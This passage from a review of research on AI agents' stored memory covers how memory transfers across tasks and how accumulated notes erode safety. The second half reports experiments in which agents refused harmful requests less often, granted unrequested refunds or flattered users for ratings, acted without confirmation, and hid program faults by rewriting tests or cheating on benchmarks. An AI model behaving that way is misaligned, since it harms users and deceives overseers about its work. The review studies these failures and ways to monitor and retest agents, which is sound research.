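According to the paper's abstract, gains rise from 8.9 to 14.0 points as the test tasks become less like the training tasks. With workflows from training tasks, however, the gains over MindAct were 8.9 points on familiar websites, 3.6 on new websites and 14.0 in new subject areas. The 14.0-point gain arose because MindAct's score fell steeply in new subject areas, while the agent with workflows scored about the same as on new websites.

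The workflows helped most in new subject areas, which is also odd, because Wang, Mao and colleagues chose those workflows at random from all the training subjects. On new websites, they chose workflows from the same subject area. They built their agent partly on another design, Synapse, so some of the gain over MindAct may come from that design rather than from the workflows.

The last column measures something different, because that agent learned from the new websites themselves. Training workflows became less useful by comparison as the tasks differed more from the training tasks. The agent using them scored 1.5 points higher than the one in the last column on familiar websites, 0.2 points lower on new websites and 2.9 points lower in new subject areas. Neither kind of workflow helped the agent finish many more tasks. Outside familiar websites, it completed 0.7% to 2.3% of whole tasks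 with workflows, and MindAct completed 1% to 2%.

### From answering questions to checking claims

Zhao and colleagues tested whether ExpeL's insights from HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions, would help on FEVER, where it judges whether claims are true. Both benchmarks use the same Wikipedia search tool, so the tasks have much in common. The agent had no stored trajectories for FEVER. Instead, GPT-4 condensed the HotpotQA insights into a short paragraph of instructions for the new task, and GPT-3.5 used these instructions to perform it.

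Without insights, the agent judged 63% of the FEVER claims correctly. It reached 65% when GPT-4 adapted the insights without seeing any examples, a gain only slightly larger than the standard error of 1.7 points. When GPT-4 also saw a few worked examples, the agent reached 70%.

The HotpotQA insights might need adapting for FEVER because "not enough information" is the correct verdict for some of its claims. One insight seemed to encourage guessing after failed searches, which could lead the agent to a wrong answer on those claims.

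The experiment doesn't show how much of the 7-point gain came from HotpotQA. GPT-4 might have written equally useful instructions from the FEVER examples alone. The agent without insights also had worked examples in its prompt, but GPT-3.5 had to draw its own conclusions from them.

### From one kind of programming to another

In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested memory transfer between six programming benchmarks. For each benchmark, the agent had a memory store built only from the other five and received the three closest memories at the start of each task. GPT-5-mini acted as the agent, judged the earlier attempts and wrote the memories.

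The study compared trajectories (without the agent's reasoning), workflows, summaries of why an attempt had succeeded or failed, and insights that left out file names and other specific details. The table gives the number of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, converted from the study's percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | No memory | Trajectories | Workflows | Summaries | Insights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
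| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | 100 | 91 | 94 | 92 | 93 | 93 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming exercises) | 100 | 47 | 49 | 47 | 46 | 47 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 100 | 73 | 77 | 77 | 76 | 77 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 89 | 28 | 24 | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| ReplicationBench (scientific code) | 90 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| MLGym-Bench (machine-learning research) | 12 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
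| Total | 491 | 257 | 262 | 264 | 268 | 275 |

Insights transferred best, adding 18 solved tasks, a gain of 3.7 percentage points. Seven of those tasks were from ReplicationBench. The paper's largest gain, 8.3 points on MLGym-Bench, comes from solving one more task. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder gained 1.8 when using insights they had generated themselves.

Trajectories did the most harm, making the agent fail four tasks on Terminal-Bench and one on MLGym-Bench that it would otherwise have solved, although they still helped slightly overall. In the household and shopping experiments, by contrast, stored trajectories helped agents more than stored lessons did. How much the tasks differ from one another may explain this. An exact command helps when it will work again, as in ALFWorld, but it can mislead an agent working in another programming language or with a different version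 of a library. In one case, the agent followed commands from a task about predicting house prices, which caused an error in its new task.

General wording alone has a smaller effect. Kim and colleagues asked a model to guess the original task from each insight, then compared the 30% that revealed the most about the task with the 30% that revealed the least. The agent averaged 53.4% over three benchmarks with the more general insights and 52.3% with the more specific ones.

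The lessons that transferred were mostly good working habits. In a GPT-5 analysis of the tasks that the agent solved only with insights, algorithms and other specific programming methods accounted for just 5.5% of the benefit. The rest came from advice such as inspecting the code before editing it, making small changes, following the required output format and testing the result. For example, one lesson from a competition problem was to write a short test directly on the command line. The agent did this while fixing a problem in Django, a web framework, that it had failed to fix without memory. A standard checklist of such habits might work as well as stored experience, and testing one would show how much the agent needed to learn for itself.

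The same habits sometimes did harm. Kim and colleagues describe three patterns among the tasks that the agent solved only without memory:

- A memory resembled the new task on the surface but led the agent to a wrong assumption. In one case, the agent applied a way of writing files in the language R to a C++ program.
- Advice about testing made the agent too confident. It ran a superficial check of its own and missed a formal requirement.
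- The agent followed a familiar routine even though the new task called for something else.

Better retrieval might prevent some of these errors, but two attempts to improve it lowered the agent's average score. Across three benchmarks, the agent averaged 63.0% when it was given the memories with the closest embeddings, 59.8% when a model chose the three most useful of 20 candidates, and 60.8% when a model rewrote the memories to suit the task. It averaged 58.4% without memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model can't easily predict at the start of a long task what the agent will need later.

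Performance rose as the store grew from quarter size to full size, and generally rose as more benchmarks contributed to it. These gains reflect wider coverage rather than lessons building on earlier ones, because the agent used no memories while gathering the experience.

The full store also beat ReasoningBank's notes from the same benchmark by an average of 2.9 points. But ReasoningBank had 97 notes and the full store had 431, so the result doesn't show that experience from other benchmarks is better than an equal amount from the same benchmark.

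### Memories written by another model

A company that replaces an agent's model will want to know whether the new model can use the old one's notes. Kim and colleagues tested this by exchanging insights between models. The scores are average single-attempt success rates on three of the benchmarks.

| Model acting as the agent | No memory (%) | Its own insights (%) | Another model's insights (%) |
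|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 54.3 | 52.8 from Qwen3-Coder, 51.8 from DeepSeek V3.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6 | 51.1 | 50.1 from GPT-5-mini |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2 | 41.3 | 41.3 from GPT-5-mini |

Insights borrowed from another model raised the average every time, but by as little as 0.3 points. Two of the three models did better with their own insights, and Qwen3-Coder did equally well with either. Kim and colleagues suggest that each model's insights reflect its own biases. The differences are small enough that some could be due to chance.

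In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller Qwen models trading instructions written by Qwen3.8-Max. They scored the models on trading returns, with penalties for breaking limits. The best instructions raised the score of a model with 27 billion weights by 1.96 points, nearly as much as the 2.19 points it gained from training on the larger model's trajectories. Models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights gained only 0.27 and 0.03 points from the same instructions.

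A weak model may therefore be unable to use advice that helps a stronger one. But having a stronger model write the advice can also make a large difference, as when GPT-4 extracted insights for GPT-3.5 in ExpeL. The trading test used models from only one family, so it provides little evidence about switching from one company's model to another's.

### When new tools arrive

A deployed agent's surroundings also change. *EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested agents as their set of tools grew over three to six stages, starting with the most commonly used tools and adding rarer ones later. Each task appeared at the first stage where all the tools it required were available, so it always required at least one new tool. By the final stage, an average of 89% of the available tools were irrelevant to a given task.

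At each stage, the agent learned from one set of tasks, and the researchers tested it on another. The table gives results for GPT-5 on 454 enterprise tasks, such as work with email, calendars and personnel records, and on 63 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a more varied benchmark. MemToolAgent stores a short account of each episode's important actions, feedback and outcome.

| What the agent stored | Enterprise tasks solved (%) | Agents' Last Exam tasks solved (%) | Tokens on enterprise tasks (millions) |
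|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 30.2 | 12.2 | 76 |
| Full trajectories | 33.0 | 7.9 | 125 |
| ReasoningBank notes | 36.9 | 11.1 | 151 |
| MemToolAgent accounts | 38.6 | 10.1 | 148 |

MemToolAgent's 8.4-point gain on the enterprise tasks amounts to about 38 tasks. Condensed experience worked better there than full trajectories, but used almost twice as many tokens as running without memory. On the other benchmark, all three kinds of memory lowered the score, but only by one to three tasks. This is weak evidence of harm, but there was no sign of the gain seen on the enterprise tasks.

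The content of the notes mattered too. When Ke and colleagues added descriptions of each tool and its inputs to ReasoningBank's notes, success fell from 36.9% to 30.3%, the same as without memory. They argue that useful experience narrows the agent's search among the tools, and that extra information can widen it again. The longer prompt may also have distracted the agent. Success was 34.4% with only the successful trajectories or only the failed ones, slightly higher than with all of them.

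MemToolAgent scored 38.6% when it learned with a growing set of tools and 37.9% when it had the complete set from the start, so the gradual arrival of tools did not seem to be the main difficulty. When it practised each task with only the necessary tools, it scored 39.1% and took 25% less time. Lessons learned with few tools therefore remained useful when the agent had many.

This is partly because the benchmark only adds tools, so a lesson about an old tool stays correct. Real software companies also change and remove tools, and a stored instruction to call a discontinued function would fail every time.

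Learning was harder when the available specialist agents changed. In a separate test on 148 enterprise tasks, a lead agent had to delegate all its work to specialists, and more of them joined at each stage. Meta-Harness, a method that rewrites the program around the agent, raised success from 8.8% to 18.5%. It reached 20.3% when all the specialists were present from the start, but that is a difference of fewer than three tasks.

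Even without memory, adding specialists could make an agent fail tasks it had previously solved. The lead agent often stopped calling specialists it had relied on before. Less commonly, it called new ones it didn't need. Methods stored from past successes helped it call more of the specialists each task required, possibly by reminding it which ones to use.

### Whether lessons survive later learning

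Lin and colleagues tracked individual lessons over time in simulated trading, using market data from the exchange Binance and artificial prices with similar properties. In each experiment, the agent could update its store after each of five learning episodes. They froze a copy of the store before the first update and after every later one, and tested each copy on separate episodes. They compared the results with those of an agent that went through the same sequence without learning.

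In the first kind of sequence, all five episodes involved the same type of market, such as one with a persistent trend. The tests used either similar episodes or ones that changed how the information was presented or who the other traders were. Trace2Skill and the four methods whose names begin with "Skill" revise a written set of instructions.

| What the agent kept | Gain on similar episodes (points) | Gain on changed episodes (points) | Tokens in the whole experiment (millions) |
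|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Recent history, not summarized | 0.54 | −0.06 | 142 |
| Reflections | 0.17 | 0.16 | 36 |
| Rules from single episodes | −0.46 | −0.17 | 36 |
| Rules supported by two episodes | −0.04 | 0.06 | 35 |
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | 70 |
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | 121 |
| SkillX | 0.25 | −0.09 | 51 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | 64 |
| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | 62 |

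Seven methods improved performance on similar episodes, but four of them did worse than the agent without memory on changed ones. SkillBoost did best in both tests, though Lin and colleagues had developed it themselves. Its results were also less dependable than the averages suggest. Lin and colleagues repeated two tests 50 times each with one SkillBoost store. The agent with the store beat the one without memory in 43 of 50 runs on a similar episode, but did worse in 48 of 50 on a changed episode.

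The order of the learning episodes could matter more than the choice of method. In one comparison, SkillOpt gained 5.6 points when five episodes came in their original order and lost 3.9 when they came in reverse. SkillBoost lost 0.2 points with the original order and gained 5.9 with the reverse.

In the second kind of sequence, the agent learned from two episodes in one type of market and then from three in unrelated types. Lin and colleagues tested it on the first type before and after the unrelated learning. An agent that never learned anything scored lower on the second test in 23.6% of cases, by chance. With the nine other methods, scores fell in 11% to 24% of cases, so later learning did not make drops in score more common.

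Some of the losses were large, however. When SkillOpt's score fell, the average drop was 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the agent without memory. SkillBoost's score rose by an average of 0.9 points after the unrelated episodes. These results are more encouraging than those from the experiments on repeated rewriting, but several of the methods had learned little that could be lost. The results also cover only three further updates, while the severe damage in the rewriting experiments often took dozens or hundreds of updates to appear.

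### Revising a lesson that no longer holds

Keeping a lesson is a fault once it is out of date. In the third kind of sequence, the agent learned from three episodes in which the market followed one pattern, then from two in which the pattern was reversed. After the reversal, a rule such as buying when prices are rising might start losing money. Lin and colleagues tested the agent under the new pattern before it had seen any evidence of the change, and again after each of the last two updates.

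No method revised its rules reliably. SkillBoost's score relative to the agent without memory rose from −0.28 to 0.38 after one update, then fell to zero after the second. SkillOpt's fell from 0.03 to −0.56, then rose to 0.44. None of the changes was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many methods.

Protection against forgetting can prevent a necessary revision. In one case, after the market changed, SkillBoost wrote several new versions of its instructions and tested them on earlier tasks and one new task. One version raised the score on the new task by 12.1 points but lowered the average on earlier tasks by 2.9. Another raised the earlier average by 5.3 points but lowered the new score by 8.9. SkillBoost rejects any version that does worse on a quarter or more of its tests, so it accepted neither. It could not detect that the earlier tests, which still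 rewarded the old pattern, had become irrelevant.

Lin and colleagues then examined such safeguards in a simpler updating system. Requiring each new version to pass tests reduced the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the system now missed a better version 16.5% of the time. Its tests agreed with later performance in only about 56% of cases, with or without the safeguards. The safeguards therefore prevented harm mainly by making the system accept fewer changes.

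Some outdated lessons are easier to catch than others. Copilot's agent, for example, can check its stored facts against the code. An agent with a rule about how a market or a group of customers behaves has no source to check it against. It has to notice that its results are getting worse and decide whether the rule or bad luck caused the decline, which is hard to do from two episodes.

### What the updates cost

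SkillBoost used 121 million tokens in the trading experiments, about 3.6 times as many as the agent without memory. Writing and revising the instructions took 22 million of the extra 87 million. The rest went mainly to testing new versions and rereading longer instructions during each episode. SkillOpt needed 36 million extra tokens. SkillBoost needed 2.4 times as many, and its overall gain was 46% larger than SkillOpt's.

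Reflections and short rules each added only about 2 million tokens, but they slightly lowered the overall score. Giving the agent its unsummarized recent history added the most tokens and also lowered the score. Across all tests, six of the nine methods did worse than no memory. Longer instructions did not reliably help either. SkillOpt kept the shortest instructions of the five skill methods and had the second-highest overall gain, while SkillX and SkillGrad wrote longer ones and scored below the agent without memory.

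## How accumulated experience changes an agent's safety behaviour

The trading experiments measured how each update affected performance. An update can also change whether an agent refuses a harmful request, or whether it asks its user before doing something irreversible. A safety test before release usually examines an agent with an empty store. After a thousand tasks, the same model reads many notes that the testers never saw, so the test results may no longer apply to the agent.

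A stored procedure may let an agent complete a task it used to fail, but stored experience may also lead it to carry out a request it once refused. *TAME* (2026) uses the term "memory misevolution" for an agent that becomes more capable and less trustworthy as its memory grows. A company that tracked only task completion rates would see such an agent improve and miss the decline in trustworthiness.

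### Fewer refusals after harmless work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses its past attempts into strategies. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and gathered strategies over three rounds of software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without the strategies in its prompt.

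With the strategies, the agent's refusal rate on these requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of cases in which it produced a working harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded, so its willingness changed more than its success rate suggests. The test used one model and had no control prompt of the same length, so the extra text, rather than the strategies, could have caused the change.

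In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and added such a control. They filled Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank with experience from harmless tasks only, then ran the agents on three safety benchmarks. BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench cover web tasks, and SafeAgentBench covers household chores. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent acted harmfully, before and after it received workflows.

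| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |

The rate also rose for the three smaller Qwen models on every benchmark. With ReasoningBank, most of the increase came early, and no model's rate returned to its original level. Retrieving more notes per task made the agent less safe.

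The control test replaced the notes with longer system instructions. GPT-4o acted harmfully in 37% of BrowserART cases without notes, 51% with notes and 38% with the longer instructions, so length alone did not cause the increase. However, the control changed the kind of text as well as its content. A stricter control would put irrelevant notes where the real ones had been, since irrelevant notes sometimes helped as much as real ones on WebArena.

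Zhao and colleagues also examined the cases that changed from safe to harmful. In most, the notes had reinforced a habit of carrying on with the task, or described an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something in a house. Harmless tasks give an agent no reason to refuse, so its store fills with examples of completing tasks.

Some of the cases reflect a change in the agent's ability rather than its willingness. The notes had corrected its output format, so it could complete a harmful task that formatting errors had previously blocked. This was the main cause in up to 17% of the changed cases on BrowserART, depending on the model, and in 18% to 39% on SafeAgentBench.

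### Pleasing the user for a good rating

An agent that stores its users' ratings can learn to get high ratings in ways that harm the user or the company. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one case, a customer-service agent offered a refund to someone who had not asked for one, because past refunds had coincided with good ratings. In another, a medical agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

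With these histories, the models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average. Without them, none of the seven models did so. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the experiment shows that models will follow a bad pattern in their ratings, but not how often real customers produce one.

In a separate simulation, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B built up its own history over 100 rounds of customer service. Its behaviour on ten test requests was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. A plausible cause, according to the logs, is that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Ten requests are too few to measure the size of the change precisely.

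Agents can also become too agreeable without any ratings. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users ask for kindness after a painful event, such as failing an exam, and let the agent write its own note about the conversation. In later sessions, the agent judged unrelated work. With such notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, compared with 21% without memory, and missed 29% of the errors in the user's mathematics, compared with 22%.

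Notes from users who complained about uncritical feedback had the opposite effect. Claude Opus 4.7 then claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without memory.

### Harmless lessons in dangerous situations

Two of the experiments by Liang and colleagues involved lessons about how to work. In one, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent later faced simulated everyday tasks with high stakes, in which it should have checked with the user before acting.

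In the other, the agent first repaired ten out-of-date tests. The programs were correct and could not be changed, so updating the tests was the right solution. It then received 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program was faulty, such as a program that gave administrator rights to any unknown type of user. In each case, the agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the fault.

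The table compares agents with no memory, with a transcript of the earlier sessions, and with the notes they had written about them.

| Model | Acted without asking (%): no memory | Transcript | Note | Hid the fault (%): no memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 34 | 79 | 11 | 45 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 23 | 58 | 12 | 9 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 14 | 39 | 3 | 1 | 82 |
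| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 17 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

When agents with notes hid a fault, they usually rewrote the test to expect the faulty result. That repair had been right during the practice tasks. Fable 5's low figure is partly due to a safety filter that ended 39% of the sessions in which the model had notes. In the remaining sessions, it hid about 9% of the faults.

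Notes mostly did more harm than transcripts because they dropped the conditions attached to the original instruction. After a user approved one deletion by saying "no need to check with me", Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user does not want to be asked for confirmation before actions. Repeated consolidation removes conditions in a similar way, but here a single note was enough. Transcripts also made every model more likely to act without asking, so keeping the full record doesn't solve the problem.

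Newer models were not reliably safer. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification, notes from the test repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate rose by only 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and 1 point for Fable 5. Because Liang and colleagues designed the later tasks to make the old lesson wrong, these rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Attackers can also plant harmful memories, but none of these experiments involved an attacker.

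### Restoring safe behaviour

Shao and colleagues added a prompt warning that told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, but it helped only partly. SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 12.5 of the 45 percentage points it had lost, and its rate of harmful results fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the cases with past ratings, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

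Storing refusals was better at limiting harmful behaviour but made the agent less useful. Zhao and colleagues had a GPT-4o agent learn from 50 harmful tasks as well as its harmless ones. Harmful behaviour rose much less when the agent's stored experience included refusals of harmful tasks, even if it also included cases where the agent had complied. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often.

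Harmful changes are easier to undo in a text store than in a model's weights. Emptying the store brings back the agent that the developers originally tested. When Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a model that had become less safe by training itself, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. Developers can return to an earlier copy of the weights, but this discards everything the model has learned since, whereas they can delete one bad lesson from a text store and keep the rest.

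*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats such controls as part of the memory mechanism. Its list includes a record of where each memory came from, limits on where it applies, an expiry date, inspection, deletion and quarantine. Deletion also has to cover any text a model has derived from the original, because deleting an episode leaves the lessons drawn from it in the store. Links from each lesson to its source, as in WikiTrace and IBM's system, make those lessons easier to find.

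### What the notes reveal to a reader

Removing a bad lesson requires someone to recognize it. Liang and colleagues had language models rate 599 notes about permission on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. The models rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, so reading the notes revealed the problem.

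The ratings did not predict well how much harm a note would do. Agents acted unsafely in 86% of episodes with the broadest notes and 79% with notes in the three narrowest levels. Deleting only the broadest notes would have left most of the danger in place. The raters were models, so the experiment doesn't directly test how well human ratings would predict harm.

For Sonnet 4.6, the harm seemed to depend on whether a note stated a standing rule. When its memory file already contained a long description of the user, its new notes stated such rules less often, and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. Notes that did state a standing rule were about as harmful as before, which suggests that the others were much less harmful. But GPT-5.6 stated a standing rule in only 15% of its notes, and its notes still made it act unsafely more often.

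A note's effect is hard to predict partly because it depends on the next task. For example, "Update the test when the program is frozen" is good advice only if the program is correct. The effect may therefore be easier to predict when the reader sees the note and the new request together. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares the two before the agent replies. It can detect, for example, that the agent has retrieved one patient's records to answer another patient's question.

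The monitor caught 97.0% of violations in a simulated medical practice and 98.4% in a simulated university office. It also raised many false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, follows approximately from the reported scores:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

Recall is the share of violations caught, and F1 combines recall and precision. The F1 score was 0.692 in the medical practice and 0.573 in the university office, with precision of about 54% and 40% respectively. False alarms might be tolerable if the system responds by withholding the suspect memories, since the agent can still attempt the task without them.

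### Testing an agent again after release

Counting violations over time is not enough to show what a store has done. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues had an agent handle the mailbox of an employee at Enron, violations accumulated both with and without memory. The emails themselves had become more sensitive as the company approached collapse. To separate the two effects, the researchers used this procedure:

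1. Build the store from the first 200 tasks and freeze a copy.
2. Give the agent a fixed set of 40 requests with this copy, without saving anything new.
3. Run the same requests without memory.
4. Count a violation against the store only if the agent was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content can be traced to a memory.
5. Repeat with larger stores, adding 200 tasks each time.

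Violations generally increased as the store grew. In the two simulated offices, systems that searched widely through a long history reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that kept only recent exchanges often stayed between 10% and 20%. In one example, a model summarized two employees' severance payments as a range of £15,000 to £25,000, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000. The researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot test, so these rates are higher than ordinary users would see. The count also leaves out any violations that memory prevented.

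When a company repeats such a test, comparing each version only with the one before could miss a gradual decline that a comparison with the original empty store would reveal. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a 1% loss of safety at each update compounds to a loss of about 40% after 50 updates (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The measured changes were often more sudden. Sonnet 5 hid 54% of the faults after a single practice repair, so even frequent tests could come too late.

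These procedures test what an agent is willing to do. Its abilities may need retesting too, because a store that helps it complete ordinary tasks could also help it complete dangerous ones. A limited search found no 2026 document in which an AI developer or outside evaluator measured dangerous capabilities with a store filled through use, or set a rule for repeating such measurements as the store grows. Such documents may still exist.

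The closest example came from Letta, the company behind one of the memory systems tested on StreamBench. Its testers gave agents prepared memories and message histories, then had another model pressure them for up to 20 turns. In one scenario, the other model tried to persuade an agent that an upgrade had made it a new being with no connection to its past. This tests how an agent behaves with a filled memory store, but the testers wrote the contents, which may differ from what an agent would accumulate over months of work.
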